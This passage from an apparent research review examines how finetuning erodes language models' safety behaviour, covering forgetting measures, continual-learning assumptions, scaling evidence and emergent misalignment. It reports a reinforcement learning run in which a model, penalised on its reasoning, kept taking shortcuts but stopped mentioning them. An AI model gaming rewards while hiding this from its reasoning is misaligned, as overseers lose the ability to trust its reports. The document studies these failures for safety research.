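Several methods appear in only one comparison. Kaczér and colleagues did not test elastic weight consolidation, A-GEM or merging, and Alssum and colleagues did not test inoculation prompting or persona steering. Inoculation seems poorly suited to preventing safety erosion from harmless data, because it needs a prompt that describes the bad behavior in the training examples, and harmless examples such as math solutions contain none.

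The two studies also used different tests: Alssum and colleagues tested models with harmful requests, while Kaczér and colleagues used open-ended questions. Since a model can become hostile and still refuse most harmful requests, success on one test doesn't imply success on the other. A provider that wanted protection from both problems would probably need to mix in both refusals and ordinary answers, and test the result with both kinds of question. Kaczér and colleagues' results suggest that mixing in too many refusals could make the model less coherent without preventing misalignment.

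## Which assumptions of continual learning fail for large language models?

Researchers developed most continual-learning methods on short sequences of labeled tasks, such as recognizing digits and then recognizing them with the pixels shuffled. Five assumptions hold almost automatically in this setting. Researchers know what the old task is and can score it, they have its data, and every task uses the same kind of loss. The network has also finished learning the old task before the new one starts, and the only harm to check for is a lower score on an old task. None of these assumptions fully holds for a chat model, though some failures matter much more than others. Chat models are also thousands of times larger than the networks in those experiments, which may change how much they forget.

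### A complete test of the old task

McCloskey and Cohen could test their network on all 17 sums in its first task, so they knew exactly what it had forgotten. The standard forgetting measure and GEM also require such a list. A developer can write a partial list of harmful requests to test refusals, but it is much less clear what a test of a model's values should contain. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that general ability covers so many domains that small reference sets can only approximate it.

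Sampling more answers lets us rule out rarer hostile behavior, but only on prompts like the ones tested. If a model gives no hostile answers in n independent tries, we can be 95% confident that the true rate on such prompts is below about 3/n, or one in a thousand after 3,000 tries. More answers to the usual questions would not have revealed, for example, that a system prompt about Python strings could bring back misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o model.

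Adding more questions of the same kind helps only slightly. Domingues and colleagues checked how well a single misalignment rate predicts a model's scores on eight behaviors. A rate based on the original eight questions left 40.5% of the variation in those scores unexplained, and one based on 56 questions still left 35.8%.

Even on a good test, the average score can hide losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so they compare answers question by question. Their forgetting score F is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Backward transfer is the share that changed from incorrect to correct.

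On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are just lucky guesses that later turn into unlucky ones. With k options and an accuracy of a before training and a′ after, the expected share is

F_chance = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′).

The first factor estimates how many correct answers were lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. Suppose a model scores 70% on 1,000 four-option questions both before and after training, but 100 answers change from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. The average stays the same, but F is 10% and F_chance is 3%, so the model forgot the answers to about 7% of the questions after correcting for chance.

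Safety researchers could track refusals request by request in the same way. They would need several answers to each request, because a model that refuses a request half the time will appear to switch from refusing to complying in a quarter of before-and-after comparisons, even if finetuning changed nothing.

### Access to the old data

Some continual learning methods need the old data throughout later training, and others need it only once beforehand, but a customer with a downloaded chat model usually has no access to the developer's safety data. If the safety behavior came from reinforcement learning, there may be no fixed set of answers to share, because the model generated them during training.

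This failure seems to matter least in practice. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado preserved refusals using a public dataset, and the original model can generate examples of ordinary behavior. When a customer finetunes through the developer's service, the assumption holds because the developer has both the old and the new data.

Merging a finetuned model with the model it came from requires only the two sets of weights, so it can be tried when training data is missing. Harmon and colleagues tested this on three 7-billion-parameter models by averaging the weights of each pair. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, even a small share of the earlier weights made the model worse than before merging, severely so for OpenThinker3. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but also lost some correct answers. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the weights may have moved too far apart, and that merging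 may work better with many models, since earlier studies often combined eight or more.

### One kind of loss

In a typical continual-learning benchmark, the data changes between tasks but the loss function stays the same. Sun and colleagues point out that this is not true of language models, because pretraining, supervised finetuning and preference training each have their own objective.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows why this matters. For a preferred answer and a rejected one, its loss is

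−log σ(β(m_preferred − m_rejected)),

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and each m is the change in that answer's log-probability since this stage of training began. Suppose the preferred answer is a refusal, and training lowers its log-probability by 5 nats but lowers that of the harmful answer by 25. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, so the model seems to have learned the preference well. But the loss that supervised finetuning would use on the same refusal has risen by 5 nats. Whether the model has "forgotten" this refusal therefore depends on which loss we use to measure it. Replaying the refusal with supervised finetuning would also teach something different from what the preference stage taught.

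Mixed losses also weaken the justification for elastic weight consolidation. Its derivation assumes the old loss is the negative log-probability of the old data, but reinforcement learning optimizes a reward instead. The Fisher values still measure how sensitive the model's outputs are to each weight, but they no longer describe what the earlier stage optimized.

Other parts of the theory still hold when the loss changes. The inner product of two losses' gradients predicts, to first order, how a small training step on one loss changes the other, whatever the losses are. Sun and colleagues' projection method preserved much of Qwen's general ability through both supervised finetuning and DPO, so projection can still help when the loss changes. Methods that match the original model's outputs avoid the problem entirely because they don't use the loss that produced those outputs.

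Sun and colleagues add that interference is only one possible cause of lost ability. Poorly chosen data, a badly specified objective or miscalibrated refusals could also cause it, and protecting old gradient directions would not fix any of these.

### An optimum of the old task

Elastic weight consolidation and the curvature formula from Mirzadeh and colleagues both assume that the old loss is at its minimum when the new training starts. A chat model is unlikely to be at the minimum of its pretraining loss, because developers normally stop pretraining when they run out of compute or data, and safety training then moves the weights again. When the old loss is not at its minimum, the first-order term does not vanish, so new training can improve an old ability as well as damage it.

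In the two-weight example, the old loss is ½(10a² + 0.1b²), with its minimum at (0, 0). Suppose the old training stopped early at (0, −1), where a has converged but b has not, because gradient descent converges slowly along flat directions. The new task again requires a + b = 1. Elastic weight consolidation with λ = 1 ends near (0.02, 0.80). The old loss has fallen from 0.05 to 0.03, but the penalty is 0.16, as if the old loss had risen sharply. The penalty measures distance from where training stopped, so it resists useful changes as well as harmful ones.

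Harmon and colleagues found many improvements of this kind in real models. Instruction tuning and reasoning training both raised math scores, and reasoning training also raised logic scores. These gains were often larger than the forgetting in the same areas. The researchers attribute much of the gain to better access to existing knowledge, since a pretrained model often needs a carefully designed prompt to use that knowledge.

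The assumption is closer to true for refusals that a model gives almost every time. The same chat model can therefore be far from an optimum on some behaviors and very close to one on others. A penalty based on distance from the old weights is poorly suited to behaviors that are far from an optimum. Projection based on loss gradients does little to protect behaviors that are very close to one, because their gradients are close to zero.

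### Harm as the loss of something old

Forgetting measures detect drops in earlier scores. A newly hostile model may have no such drop, because it can keep its knowledge, coding ability and most of its refusals. We could avoid this by treating "does not threaten users" as an old skill and measuring how much of it the model has lost, which is roughly how the shift scores from Domingues and colleagues work. But someone has to think of the behavior first, so the test can again be incomplete. This problem is more serious here because training can produce dispositions that nobody has listed.

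Some new dispositions also come from incentives, with no sign that the model has lost anything. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google looked back at a small reinforcement learning run, separate from its production models, that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high score without really doing the task. The penalty had mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well, which gave the model a reason to stop mentioning shortcuts whether or not it stopped taking them.

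During training, shortcut-related language in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The drop in shortcut-related language would therefore have made the model look much better behaved than it was.

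A comparison run helps rule out forgetting. When Google computed the penalty without using the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. If ordinary training had been overwriting the model's habit of mentioning them, the mentions should have declined in that run too. The evidence comes from only two small runs, but it fits the incentive explanation well.

None of the remedies for forgetting addresses this cause directly. Replaying old reasoning or penalizing changes in the model's outputs might slow the shift, but the reward would still favor silence. The better fix is to change the reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

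### Larger pretrained models forget less

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, gave early evidence that scale might solve much of the problem. They pretrained image classifiers of different sizes on about 14 million images, then finetuned each one on two tasks in turn, each of which was to tell five kinds of object apart. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the first task while learning the second, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. For comparison, an earlier study had found losses of close to 40 points in a network with no protection against forgetting, 20 with elastic weight consolidation and 5 with replay.

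The pretrained models might have forgotten less partly because they were more accurate on the first task, so the researchers stopped finetuning some of them early to match the accuracy of models trained from scratch. The pretrained models still forgot less. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones if they were pretrained, but not if they were trained from scratch.

Ramasesh and colleagues also found that larger pretrained models represented different kinds of object in more nearly perpendicular directions. This could explain the result, because training on one kind of object should then interfere less with the others. But if two behaviors share a direction because they have similar meanings, a larger model won't necessarily separate them.

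The benefit depended on how varied the new tasks were. In a sequence of ten similar tasks, the largest vision transformer lost an average of only 1.8 points per task. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) likewise found that a pretrained image model forgot little when it learned similar tasks, but more when the tasks were varied. Language models forgot less on sequences of 5 and 15 tasks when they were larger or had more varied pretraining data.

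Later studies turned these trends into formulas. The constants for math problems in Bethune and colleagues' formula, described earlier, imply that doubling a model's size cuts the main term by about 40%. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) studied LoRA instead of full finetuning. It measured forgetting as the cross-entropy between the finetuned model's predictions and the original's, which captures changes in behavior rather than lost accuracy. Forgetting rose linearly as the loss on the new task fell, and it followed a power law in the number of parameters trained and the number of steps. Finetuning also degraded the model's safety and reasoning.

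That paper concludes that forgetting is a consequence of successful finetuning. This may be true of supervised finetuning with LoRA, but it is too strong as a general rule. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could reach the same accuracy on a new task with much less forgetting.

### More pretraining can make a model fragile

Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting in every model they tried. But in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that it harmed OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They call this "catastrophic overtraining" and attribute it to weights that become more sensitive to any change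 as pretraining continues.

The two results may describe different ranges of training tokens per parameter. OLMo's three trillion tokens come to about 3,000 per parameter. Bethune and colleagues cite 20 as a standard ratio for making the best use of compute, and up to 192 with methods designed for small models. Developers often go well beyond these ratios because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a large one. The damage could therefore be worst in the small open models that customers most often finetune themselves.

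*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* gives some support to the sensitivity explanation. Models pretrained to reach flat minima had similar or worse pretraining loss than ordinary models, but a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. This advantage did not shrink in larger models and sometimes grew. Developers therefore cannot use low pretraining loss or size alone to predict how well a model will withstand finetuning.

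### Knowledge loss in developers' own training

Harmon and colleagues studied what happens to models' knowledge when their developers train them further. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training, on 12 benchmarks divided into about 100 subjects. After correcting for chance, they called forgetting low if the model lost less than 10% of its answers, moderate between 10% and 20%, and high above 20%.

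| Further training | Forgetting | Main gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More pretraining on code or math | Low to moderate | Few outside the new domain |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest for culture and general knowledge | Math |
| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | Mostly low, but high for culture | Math and logic |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | Low | Math problems with written answers |
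| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

Larger models usually forgot less, and the forgetting was much milder than most earlier work on continual learning would suggest. One study that Harmon and colleagues review had found that forgetting increased with model size.

The data probably explains part of the difference. OpenThinker models, which were trained on a broad mix of subjects, mostly showed low to moderate forgetting. OpenCodeReasoner models were trained on a narrower set of coding problems and forgot a lot. A broad mix works somewhat like replay because it keeps exercising many old abilities. Customers' datasets are usually narrow, so the reassuring results for developers' pipelines may not apply to them.

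Changes in answer format also explained some of the apparent forgetting. A coding model might answer a question about a US president correctly and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. Other models gave a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish lost knowledge from a failure to express it. Zheng and colleagues found the same ambiguity with invented biographies.

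Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. They compared released models that also differed in data and training length, so their result is weaker evidence about the training method than an experiment that holds the prompts fixed.

### Emergent misalignment does not shrink with size

Early reports of emergent misalignment suggested that it grew with model size, since it was weak or absent in many smaller models. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it in a model with 0.5 billion parameters by finetuning on bad advice instead of insecure code. So part of the original difference between small and large models came from the finetuning data.

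Later comparisons disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found that they were, and Kaczér and colleagues' unprotected 32-billion-parameter model became more misaligned than their 7-billion-parameter one. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Their figures show little effect even within model families, where models differ less in other ways. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B were statistically tied, and Qwen3-32B was slightly less affected than Qwen3-8B.

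The two least affected models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were also the newest. Newer training methods might make models more resistant, but release date did not predict susceptibility among the other models, and Qwen's result may reflect how LoRA interacts with its architecture. Domingues and colleagues finetuned each model only once per dataset, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

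Larger models usually lose less knowledge during finetuning, but emergent misalignment shows no such trend with size. We would expect this if emergent misalignment comes mainly from generalization, since a larger model can retain more old knowledge but is no less able to generalize broadly from bad examples. Safety erosion may not follow the knowledge trend either. When Ji and colleagues trained models on unsafe answers, safety initially fell more steeply in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters.

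### The gap between tested and deployed models

Most experiments on protecting refusals used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Kaczér and colleagues compared defenses against emergent misalignment in models with up to 32 billion, and Domingues and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion. Leading companies generally do not publish the sizes of their closed models, but some open models give an idea of the gap. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, roughly 100 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter models common in this research. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion, or roughly 140 times as many.

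Both models use only a small part of their weights for each token, about 37 billion and 32 billion parameters, which complicates the comparison. By that measure, they are about five times the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. It is unclear whether the total number of parameters or the number used per token matters more for interference. Using different weights for different tokens could keep some behaviors separate, but only if finetuning data and harmful requests activate different parts of the network.

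Extrapolating from small models would be risky. With Bethune and colleagues' constants for math problems, their formula predicts that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would forget about a hundredth as much as their largest model, apart from a constant term. But they measured the trend over a 30-fold range of model sizes, and this prediction extends it by another factor of 500. The formula also predicts loss on pretraining text, not changes in refusals.

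The evidence on emergent misalignment is less limited by model size, because researchers have produced the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both deployed commercially. Inoculation prompting has also worked in GPT-4.1 and in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. Elastic weight consolidation, gradient projection and Dark Experience Replay have not had comparable safety tests at that scale.
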